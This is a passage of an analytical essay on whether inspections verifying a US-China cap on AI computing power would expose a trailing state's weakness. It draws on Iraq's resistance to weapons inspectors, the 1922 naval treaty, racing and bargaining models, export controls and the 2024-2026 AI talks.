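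According to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz finds no evidence for the Iran explanation and plenty against it. "No evidence" seems too strong given the FBI interview. But the recordings are better evidence than what Saddam told an interrogator years later, because they date from the time of the obstruction and he had no reason to expect that foreigners would hear them. They don't rule out that he also enjoyed some ambiguity, particularly in public speeches meant for the region.

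Saddam may also have thought that defiance carried little risk. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how Iraqis would delay inspectors for an hour or two while emptying a site. The worst he expected was more sanctions and very limited air strikes. According to the journal, he also thought that the United States must already know the true state of his programmes. If so, he had little reason to expect that American analysts would mistake blocked access to a palace for proof of a weapons programme.

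### What the Americans concluded

According to the Foreign Service Journal, many of them did come to assume, mistakenly, that whenever Iraq was deceptive, it was because it had weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might also fear for his own safety, but Coe and Vaynman find that most senior officials saw his refusals as a sign of guilt.

Saddam's fear of assassins made a blocked visit much weaker evidence of weapons. Suppose an analyst gives Iraq a 50% chance of having banned weapons and expects an armed Iraq to block a sensitive visit 90% of the time. If the analyst expects a disarmed Iraq to do so only 10% of the time, one blocked visit raises the probability of weapons from 50% to 90%. But if the analyst knows that Saddam fears assassins and would block the visit 80% of the time even with no weapons to hide, the same refusal raises it only to 53%.

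The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British air strikes on targets that included buildings of Saddam's security services. *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter, 2000) noted that they had still not returned 18 months later, although the Security Council had created a new inspection body. Without them, analysts had even less evidence. An article published by the Arms Control Association argued for resuming inspections but still considered it likely that Saddam was rebuilding some programmes.

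In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that this judgment rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had hidden its programmes skilfully in the past, the agencies weren't surprised to find little direct evidence of them, and the lack of evidence could hardly count in Iraq's favour.

Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002 and gave them access to his palaces. They found no stockpiles, but the United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. The invading troops carried chemical protection suits because their commanders expected Iraq to use chemical weapons. Doubt about what Iraq had did not deter the attack and helped the American government make the case for it.

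### How long secrecy helped

Khrushchev, Saddam and China's leaders in the 1970s all faced rivals that overestimated them. Wu thinks this made China's rivals more cautious, but American leaders became more active in 1961 and 2003. One likely reason is that they thought they could still counter the threat. The United States could answer a growing Soviet missile force by building more missiles. It could also invade Iraq before Iraq obtained a nuclear weapon, and it was willing to face chemical weapons to do so. A weak state gains more from doubt about weapons that it might already be able to use, and that its rival couldn't survive unharmed, than from doubt about weapons it might have in a few years.

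Khrushchev kept the size of his missile force uncertain for about four years after the first R-7 test, until satellites revealed it. The bluff might have protected the Soviet Union through a dangerous period if he had used those years to build a large force, but he built slowly while the United States built fast. Secrecy can give a weak state time, but the state gains little if its rival uses the same time to prepare for the strength it claims to have.

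Governments also hid weakness from people at home. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam surprised his own generals late in 2002 by telling them that Iraq had no banned weapons. During the talks on the INF Treaty in the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power, according to Coe and Vaynman. The leaders overruled the military and accepted inspectors. A refusal that looks like national strategy may therefore come from a ruler or an army protecting itself.

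These cases can show how fear of exposure works, but not how common it is, because Britain, the Soviet Union and Iraq were chosen for having resisted inspectors. To estimate how likely a weak state is to refuse, a researcher would have to count all the weak states that received a serious proposal for inspections, including those that agreed readily and so left historians little to explain. The count would also need strong states that refused, since American officials turned inspectors away from their factories too.

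## What AI monitoring would tell a rival, and how the rival could use it

Inspectors verifying compliance with an AI cap could expose a trailing state's weakness only by revealing something its rival doesn't already know. American analysts can already test Chinese AI models, photograph data centres from space and follow much of the trade in chips. They are less uncertain about China's AI than foreign governments were about its early missiles, when nobody outside China could tell whether the crews were able to fire them.

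### What outsiders can already measure

Once a developer releases a model, anyone can run the same tests on it and its competitors. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests to put models released at different times on one scale. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

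Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. They trailed by 8 points on the index, a gap Epoch AI compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this is also a rough measure of China's lag.

Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But developers can tune a model to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results from public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months,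 the lag would be about eight. The private results may exaggerate the gap, however, because testers sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that run them poorly. Kyle Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, put China's best models "several months or more" behind.

Outsiders know the gap between the two states' released models to within several months. Inspectors who counted chips would not narrow that range much, because test scores measure capability more directly than chip numbers do.

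Chip production is also partly visible, since about 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The think tank IFP estimates that without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in AI computing power produced in 2026, depending on which number format the comparison uses for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's main designer of advanced AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year.

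Outsiders have mapped China's AI data centres too. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the US intelligence company Strider and the US non-profit SCSP, includes a map of them and case studies of individual sites. Such maps need frequent updating. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile, because China is building to close the gap while power shortages, permits and political opposition slow construction in the United States.

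### What stays doubtful

Nobody outside China can say confidently how much computing power the country has. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports an official total of 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10²¹ operations a second. That would equal about 1.9 million H100s if the operations were of the same kind as the 10¹⁵ a second used earlier for an H100. The official total is more than 6,000 times the Chinese computing power in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Some experts suspect that China has a "dark pool" of unreported machines, but this ratio is a poor guide to how many there are, because the Top500 lists only machines whose owners submit results and tests them on high-precision arithmetic that AI training doesn't need.

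Smuggled chips add to the doubt. A report presented in *Compute Policy*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, catalogues evidence of smuggling in substantial quantities. These chips don't appear in the customs records of sales to China, and their owners have good reason to hide them. IFP's estimate of the American advantage assumes that no chips are smuggled.

Another unknown is yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. A factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 chips on each, makes 180,000 working chips at a 30% yield and 360,000 at a 60% yield. A satellite image of the factory would look the same in both cases, but an inspector who counted the finished chips would know the difference. The House Select Committee on China reports that the country still can't make frontier AI chips "at the scale, yield, or sophistication its ambitions require", but that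 statement doesn't quantify the shortfall.

Companies' own publications leave gaps as well. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model with 2,788,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that this covered only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. An inspector checking a data centre's activity register would see those experiments and could work out how much computing power the company needs to make progress.

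Unreleased models and secret state projects are the hardest things to judge from outside. A laboratory may use a strong model internally for months before selling access, and a military laboratory may never release one. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* says the competition is difficult to assess partly because the information environment is opaque. It adds that an analyst needs expertise in fields as different as chipmaking and power generation.

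### What "Plan A" would disclose

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published one of the most revealing proposals, *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group calls this course "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the verification in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It would work like this:

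1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and put auditors in the factories.
2. They locate the existing chips, using manufacturers' customer records and the visible size of large data centres.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side may send auditors and install monitoring equipment.

Under the plan, data centres that train frontier models would also publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Data centres that only serve customers could keep their work private.

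Monitoring would remove most of the doubts described above. Auditors in the factories would learn the yield, and a state would have to declare its smuggled chips or risk getting caught with them. The rival would know how many chips the state had, where they were and how the state was using them. Revealing the number and revealing the locations expose the state in different ways, as the example of the 20 missiles showed.

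The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips, so the untraced 1.5% would be about 300,000. If all of them were as good as H100s, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under two hours. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with such a small share of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This would help keep the plan stable, but it would also mean that a trailing state that relied on secrecy could hide only a project that would not worry its rival much.

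Alexander thinks China would have an extra reason to accept the agreement, because an enforced tie is better than losing a race. Both countries would raise the permitted level of AI together, so a state that had just revealed its weakness would gain ground while the agreement lasted. The danger is that if the agreement ended, the rival would have an accurate picture of the weaker state and be free to use it.

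### Tightening export controls

A rival that knew what was holding back China's chip industry could aim its export controls at that bottleneck. If inspectors found that Chinese factories could make enough processors but couldn't get enough high-bandwidth memory for them, the United States and its allies could concentrate on restricting memory and the machines that make it. If low yields were the problem, they might restrict spare parts and repairs instead.

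But doubt about China's level does little to restrain export controls now. Officials in Washington already know that chips are China's weak point. David Feith, who argues for stricter controls, calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. The House Select Committee blames gaps in policy and enforcement for the United States' failure to make full use of this dependence, and inspectors' reports wouldn't close those gaps.

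American policy has also moved toward both looser and tighter export controls for reasons unrelated to what Washington knows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how the United States stopped automatically refusing licences to sell China a class of chips just below the frontier. It now considers applications case by case and caps total shipments at half of the equivalent shipments to American users. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that a House committee, meanwhile, advanced the MATCH Act, which would bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones.

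Export licences can serve as monitoring. American exporters must find out who will use the chips and for what. Fudan University warns that Washington may require monitoring of licensed chips for as long as they are in use, and cites bills in Congress that would require controlled chips to report their location. A Chinese company that accepts such conditions reveals part of what a treaty inspector would want to know, but gets no limit on American AI in return.

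An inspection could lead to tighter controls whatever inspectors found. If they found that China had fewer chips than expected, officials might conclude that the controls were working and tighten them further. If they found more, officials might conclude that chips were getting past the controls and try to close the gaps. A trailing state therefore has reason to fear disclosing its chip supply even if the figures would make it look strong.

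### Racing for a decisive lead

The argument about exposure is more persuasive when the leading state is deciding whether to keep a cap it has signed. Suppose that breaking the cap and racing pays the leading state 10 if the rival is at least 12 months behind, because it can then build up a decisive lead before the rival responds. If the rival is closer than that, racing costs it 8, and keeping the cap pays 0. The leading state puts the odds of a gap of 12 months or more at 30%. Racing is then worth

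0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6

and the leading state keeps the cap. An inspection then shows that the gap is 14 months. Racing is now worth 10, so the leading state races. The trailing state is exactly as weak as it was before the inspectors came, but it has lost the doubt that was keeping its rival inside the agreement.

The result depends on what the leading state believed at first. Racing breaks even for it at a probability of 8/18, or about 44%. If it had started at 60%, racing would have been worth 2.8, and it would have left the cap without any inspection. An inspection that revealed a gap of only seven months would then have saved the agreement, so the trailing state would have had good reason to invite the inspectors in.

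Inspectors would count chips and have to estimate from the count how many months behind the state is. Suppose they report a low count 90% of the time when the gap is at least 12 months and 20% of the time when it is smaller. A low count would then raise the rival's estimate of the probability of a large gap from 30% to 66%, which makes racing worth about 3.9. In this example, even rough information is enough to make the cap fail. It also puts stronger states at risk, since a state only seven months behind has a 20% chance of looking weak enough to race against.

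Uncertainty about its AI seems to protect a trailing state much less than uncertainty about nuclear retaliation would. Healey thought a 5% chance of retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, because a single warhead could destroy a city. In the racing example, the leading state holds back only if it sees at least a 56% chance that racing will fail. For a 5% chance to be enough, the loss from failure would have to be 190, or 19 times the prize. A trailing state with a weaker AI model has no obvious way to threaten a loss that large, so the leading state could race even if it were quite unsure about its rival.

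There is also no cap on AI to break yet, and American uncertainty about China seems to encourage racing more than restraint. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume so, according to The Washington Times (2025). His commission had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches humans in all areas. If American leaders hurry because they imagine a strong secret Chinese programme, an inspection that found none might calm them.

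Even under a cap, a leading state might profit from what it learned from monitoring without racing at full speed. Scher and Thiergart observe that international cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead. The United States could then regulate frontier AI through domestic law without worrying about developers elsewhere, at least for a while. A leading state that discovered its lead was large and stable might leave the agreement because it no longer saw a need for it.

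### When a clear lead slows the leader

Some people want a larger American lead so that the United States can be more cautious. IFP recommends extending the lead to give the country more time to manage the risks of automating AI research. On this view, a government cuts corners when it feels a rival close behind but can stop to test its systems when it is sure of its lead. If so, an inspection that exposed the trailing state's weakness would make the leading state slow down.

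Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this possibility in a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

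In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. They compare what happens when teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They conclude that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

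Suppose two teams know both capabilities. Let d be the leader's advantage in capability and e the enmity between the teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team must go below s − d to overtake it. The other team prefers this to losing if s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > d/e. The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, or full safety if d/e is above 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead accepts a 20% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk.

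The table gives the average chance of disaster with two teams, worked out from the model's rules.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 1 | Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In all three columns, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, but governments usually have some idea of their own. An inspection corresponds to the step from the second row to the third, where a team also learns its rival's capability. This step makes no difference on average in the first column, reduces the danger in the second, and increases it in the third, where capability varies more widely.

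So the model doesn't support a general claim that exposing a weak rival makes the leader more reckless. When both capabilities are known, a wide gap makes the leader more careful, and the danger comes from exposing a narrow one. The racing example suggested the opposite because it rewarded the leading state for getting far ahead. In the model, one side wins whatever the margin, and the only question is how carefully it wins. Which is closer to the truth depends on what the leading government wants. A government that wants control over its rival would see a wide gap as an opportunity, while one that mainly fears losing would be reassured by it.

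The model also has no cap, no inspectors and no chance for the teams to make a deal. Capabilities are fixed from the start, so a team can't use what it learns to hold its rival back. A government that found it was a year ahead could both slow its own training and tighten export controls to keep its lead.

### Driving a harder bargain

A leading state can also use what it learns to ask for more in negotiations, without breaking an agreement or restricting trade. Suppose it wants a concession in return for joining a cap, such as a lower limit on its rival's chips. A rival that is far behind would give up something worth 6 to get the deal, while one that is close behind would give up only 2. The leading state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is far behind.

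If the leading state demands 2, either kind of state accepts, so it is certain to get 2. If it demands 6, only the weaker kind accepts, so the demand is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 on average. It therefore demands 2 without an inspection, but 6 once an inspection shows that the other state is far behind. The trailing state is then 4 worse off, although nobody has attacked it or raced against it.

Uncertainty about the rival's strength can also prevent a deal. Suppose the leading state thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is far behind and would accept a demand for 6. The demand then has an expected value of 3.6, which is enough for the leading state to take the risk. If the rival is actually close behind, it refuses, and both states lose a deal they wanted. The rival would have gained by letting inspectors see how strong it was.

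Doubt probably matters more in bargaining than in the other uses, because the leading state can exploit what it learns without much risk. It only has to realize how badly the other side wants an agreement. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the Plan A scenario, one of the people behind the scenario replies that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal than the party in the lead.

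Even the critique gives reasons to doubt that China would see things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, but lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and older kinds of chips. A government with those strengths may not feel desperate about a gap in AI, in which case showing its rival the exact size of the gap would do it little harm. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, sees China as more reluctant. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

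It is hard to tell whether doubt is holding back American demands, because the two governments have not started bargaining over a cap. Kimmel polled experts who had taken part in official talks between them. They gave only two of 12 possible topics for an AI dialogue a better than even chance of producing progress, and neither would require anyone to count chips. The two topics were nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software.

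### Sabotage and attack

Inspectors who visited a data centre could learn how to disable it. They would see where the power comes in, how the cooling works and perhaps which software controls both. Vaynman and Volpe warn that a rival can use what inspectors learn to plan the bombing of factories in a war, or to find more ways to sabotage them in peacetime.

Satellites have already found the largest data centres, so inspectors would reveal more about the locations of smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart explain that a treaty might cover those too, because developers are getting better at training one model across several buildings, and a few sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a forbidden run. If monitoring spread to these sites, the rival would learn about facilities that the trailing state might have expected to survive an attack.

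China's nuclear and conventional forces, rather than doubt about how good its models are, seem to deter the United States from attacking its data centres. Those forces could retaliate whether China's AI was seven months behind or 14. The models themselves wouldn't be much of a deterrent. A copy of a trained model fits on a few storage drives and would easily survive the bombing of every large data centre. But its owner couldn't run it on a large scale without thousands of working chips, whereas a surviving missile needs only its launcher and crew.

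Inspections that reveal a state's weakness might even make an attack on it less likely, because a leading state would have a stronger motive to sabotage a rival that was about to overtake it than one that was falling further behind. If so, a trailing state that is secretly catching up has the most reason to fear inspectors.

Besides information, Plan A would give each side the ability to destroy the other's newly built computing power if the agreement broke down, using remote switches or other means. Supporters of the scenario expect this threat to deter both sides from cheating. According to the critique, however, a country whose economy depended less on AI chips, possibly China, could trigger the destruction on purpose and come out ahead. The leading state would be more vulnerable under this arrangement because it would have more to lose.

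### What else inspectors would see in a data centre

AI inspections might reveal much more than a country's AI capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe point out that a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, because nuclear technology has few uses and its owners keep it apart from everything else. States have accepted intensive nuclear inspections partly for this reason. A technology with many uses is not kept separate in this way.

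A treaty on drones, for example, might limit only armed ones, but inspectors would have to visit civilian factories to make sure nobody was building armed drones there. The inspectors would then learn how many drones of all kinds the country could make in a war. They might also pick up trade secrets, such as the design of an advanced power system, and pass them to their own industry.

AI chips are more like drones than reactors in this respect. The same racks can train a model for a bank and, later that day, analyse satellite images for an army. To check that a data centre is not breaking a cap, inspectors have to account for its other work too. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, in which the inspecting side reruns part of a declared job to see whether it gets the same result. In another, it gets temporary access to the code. Either could reveal what the host's companies and armed forces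 use AI for, unless both sides trusted the place where the checking was done.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six ways of checking compliance, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. Some involve devices that intercept the data passing between chips. They accept that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information, and they would limit verification to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. That limit would exclude most ordinary businesses but still cover an intelligence service with a large data centre of its own.

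All of this applies whether or not the host is behind in AI. A trailing state with a strong army might keep inspectors out to protect that army, in which case its rival would learn little about the state's chips from the refusal.

### What the leading state would give away

Inspections also put the leading state's own secrets at risk, as the CIA warned in its 1951 report.

In AI, better methods can make up for having fewer chips. Suppose the leading state has ten times as much computing power as its rival and its methods get twice as much out of each operation, giving it an overall advantage of 20 to 1. If the rival's inspectors learn those methods, the advantage falls to 10 to 1. The leading state's inspectors can count the rival's chips, but that changes only their estimate of the advantage, which stays at 20 to 1.

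These losses also differ in how long they last. The trailing state is harmed only if its rival acts on what it has learned, and a promise or a threat might prevent that. The leading state can't make its methods secret again once its rival has learned them. Fear of such losses is already strong in Washington, where officials and companies complain of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Fudan University's researchers cite a warning by the American developer Anthropic that distillation, loopholes in export controls and the use of data centres abroad could cut China's lag to a few months.

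Plan A would require both sides to publish their research methods, and the United States would lose more by doing so. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, supports this openness because outsiders could see what was dangerous and stop it, but acknowledges that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Chinese developers that already publish their models have fewer secret methods to lose.

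Whether monitoring hurts the weaker state most therefore depends on what inspectors examine. A trailing state has the most to fear from an agreement that lets inspectors count chips but not look at code. The leading state could accept that agreement fairly comfortably, since most people already know it has the chips. If inspectors need access to code and training methods, the leading state has the stronger reason to keep them out.

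## Exposure compared with other reasons to refuse a cap

A trailing state that turns down a cap on AI may want to stop inspectors from finding out how weak it is. At least four other motives would lead it to the same answer:

- It fears lock-in, because the cap would keep it behind.
- It suspects that its rival is using talk of safety to contain it.
- Its leaders want to keep secrets from people at home.
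- It expects to catch up and would rather negotiate then.

A trailing state has a strong reason to accept a cap, because the leading state would reach the limit first and so be slowed more. If the trailing state refuses, asking what change in the offer would lead it to accept makes its motives easier to tell apart.

### What each motive predicts

A negotiator could set the cap at the leading state's current level, so that the leading state stops building and the trailing state may build up to it. A cap at parity would go further and make the two equal from the start, which would require the leading state to cut back. The negotiator could also keep the cap unchanged and change the monitoring, so that it confirms a state is under the cap without showing how far under.

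| Motive | Cap at the leading state's level | Cap at parity | Monitoring that hides the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of exposure | Refuses if inspectors would count its chips | Refuses, since equalizing requires a count | Accepts |
| Fear of lock-in | Accepts if it can get enough chips to reach the ceiling | Accepts | Makes no difference |
| Suspicion of containment | Refuses while export controls continue | Accepts only if the leading state cuts first | Makes little difference, and it may distrust the devices |
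| Domestic secrecy | Refuses if outsiders enter secret sites | Refuses if outsiders enter secret sites | Accepts only if no outsiders enter and the results stay private |
| Hope of catching up | Delays until it has caught up | Accepts, unless it expects to pull ahead | Makes no difference |
| Wish to slow the leading state | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts with or without it |

Hiding the size of the gap fully removes only one reason to refuse a cap, the fear of exposure. A state with other reasons may also refuse ordinary inspections, so a refusal is weak evidence of that fear. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that fear of exposure is a state's main motive. If it is, the analyst expects a 90% chance that the state will refuse ordinary inspections, and if it isn't, an 80% chance. A refusal then raises the probability that fear of exposure is the main motive only from 25% to 27%.

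Suppose the state now gets the same offer, but with monitoring that hides the gap, and that it would accept 70% of the time if exposure is its main motive and 20% of the time otherwise. If it accepts, the probability that exposure is its main motive rises from 27% to 57%. If it refuses, the probability falls to 12%.

### When a cap locks a state in

How much a state loses through lock-in depends on the form of the cap and on how fast the state's computing power would have grown without it. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72% of the world's AI computing power and China has 10%. The table shows China's total as a share of the American total after three years, assuming that the American total would double every year without an agreement.

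| Agreement | If China can double its total every year | If China can triple its total every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 47% |
| Both freeze where they are | 14% | 14% |
| Ceiling at the present American total | 100% | 100% |

A freeze would leave China no worse off relative to the United States if China would otherwise only have kept pace, but much worse off if it would otherwise have grown faster. With a cap at the present American total, China would catch up in under three years even if it only doubled its total each year. Without a cap, it would take almost five years to catch up at the faster rate and would never catch up at the slower one.

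Salib's claim that China won't accept permanent second place is therefore a good objection to a freeze or an unequal ratio, but a weaker one to a ceiling that China could reach. China would need enough chips to reach it, though, and American export controls are meant to limit its supply. A ceiling also offers little to a government that expects to overtake the United States.

### Japan and the battleship ratio

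At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted an inferior position without any inspections. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building battleships, scrap many of those they had, and keep the rest in a ratio close to their existing strength. Japan would be allowed 60% as much tonnage as the United States. Its delegation, led by the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, wanted 70%.

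Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be 50% larger than the defending fleet. If Japan had 70% of the American tonnage, the American fleet would be about 43% larger than Japan's. If Japan had 60%, the American fleet would be 67% larger.

American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo told Katō that he could fall back to 65% and, if he had to, to 60%, provided that the United States did not strengthen its Pacific bases. The American negotiators held out for 60% and got it in December, in return for a ban on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The treaty eventually allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At 70%, Japan would have had another 52,500 tons, enough for one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

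Hughes might have insisted on 60% anyway, since it was his opening proposal. If the telegrams did stiffen his position, Japan got a worse deal because its minimum terms were exposed, and the Americans learned those terms without sending an inspector. Japan found out only in 1931, when Yardley published a book about his work, so fear of this exposure can't have affected its decision to sign.

Katō signed mainly because an unlimited race looked worse. The navy was taking nearly a third of Japanese government spending, and he thought that a much richer country, which could build faster, would pull even further ahead of Japan without a cap to restrain it.

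Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. By 1934 they had won control of naval policy, and Japan demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Both refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Lock-in is enough to explain this departure without exposure, although the treaty's advantages had outweighed lock-in for 12 years.

Japan became more secretive about its battleships after it left the naval treaty system, when it had strength to hide. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked whether Japan was building any battleships above the old limit of 35,000 tons. Japan refused to tell them. It was already building the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons.

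In 1935 Nazi Germany accepted a lower ratio than Japan's when it agreed with Britain to keep its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. But its fleet was so small that the limit left it room for years of building. Adolf Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before Germany had reached the limit. A state may accept a low rank fairly easily if the cap doesn't yet limit what it can do.

### Chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and emissions

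China accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997. The convention requires every member to give up chemical weapons completely, so it doesn't hold any member to a smaller arsenal than another's. Inspectors routinely visit declared sites, including ordinary chemical plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any place in another member's territory, although the host may cover sensitive equipment. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. China also stood to gain from joining, because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

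China refuses to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons. Its officials consistently argue that the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals and must make deep cuts first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, said that China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to its level, but that he knew this wouldn't happen. On the 2026 estimates, the United States would have to give up more than four-fifths of its military stockpile to match China's.

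Fu objected to inequality, as a state that feared lock-in would be expected to do. A state that mainly feared exposure should dislike parity at a low number, because inspectors would have to count a small force very precisely. But Fu expected the United States to refuse his offer, so he risked nothing by making it, and the offer is weak evidence of what China would do if the United States accepted.

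The contrast between chemical and nuclear weapons doesn't show whether lock-in or exposure explains China's refusal either. The chemical weapons treaty applies the same rules to every member, and China can comply without revealing secrets on which its safety depends. Nuclear talks would start from unequal arsenals and might also reveal how to attack China's deterrent. Either concern would therefore lead China to accept the chemical weapons treaty and refuse nuclear talks.

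The motives are easier to tell apart in climate negotiations, because emissions figures do little to help anyone plan an attack. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries and none for China, which counted as a developing country. At Copenhagen in 2009, China brought its own target but resisted outside checks on its progress, citing sovereignty. The negotiators settled on "international consultations and analysis" with a promise to respect national sovereignty. China evidently dislikes outside inspection even when it would reveal no military weakness.

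### The AI talks of 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as an American effort to hold China back.

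Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser to President Joe Biden, told the newspaper that China naturally views any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". His remark concerns limits, with or without inspectors, so it is stronger evidence that China fears containment than that it fears exposure. It is also an American official's account of Chinese thinking. The Biden administration had imposed sweeping controls on chip sales to China, which gave Beijing good reason to be suspicious.

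Sullivan also thought Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match humans in every field, so warnings about losing control of it seemed abstract to them. A government that doesn't see the danger has less reason to accept a cap. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested as it claims. He thinks it is behind because it lacks the means to keep up, not because it chose to be.

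In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited neither side's AI and needed no inspectors.

In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", War on the Rocks reports. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although the Geneva talks had come two years earlier. The ministry placed the dialogue under the countries' trade consultations. This arrangement may suit China, which had brought up export controls in Geneva, but it may also have been practical, because Bessent and He were already in charge of the trade talks.

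Donald Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

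Even this modest channel would carry sensitive information, because a government that warns its rival about a runaway model also reveals that it has one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect what they send through it. A trailing state would probably reveal more about its strengths than its weaknesses through such warnings, since a weak model is less likely to cause an international incident.

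Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was still no public explanation of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

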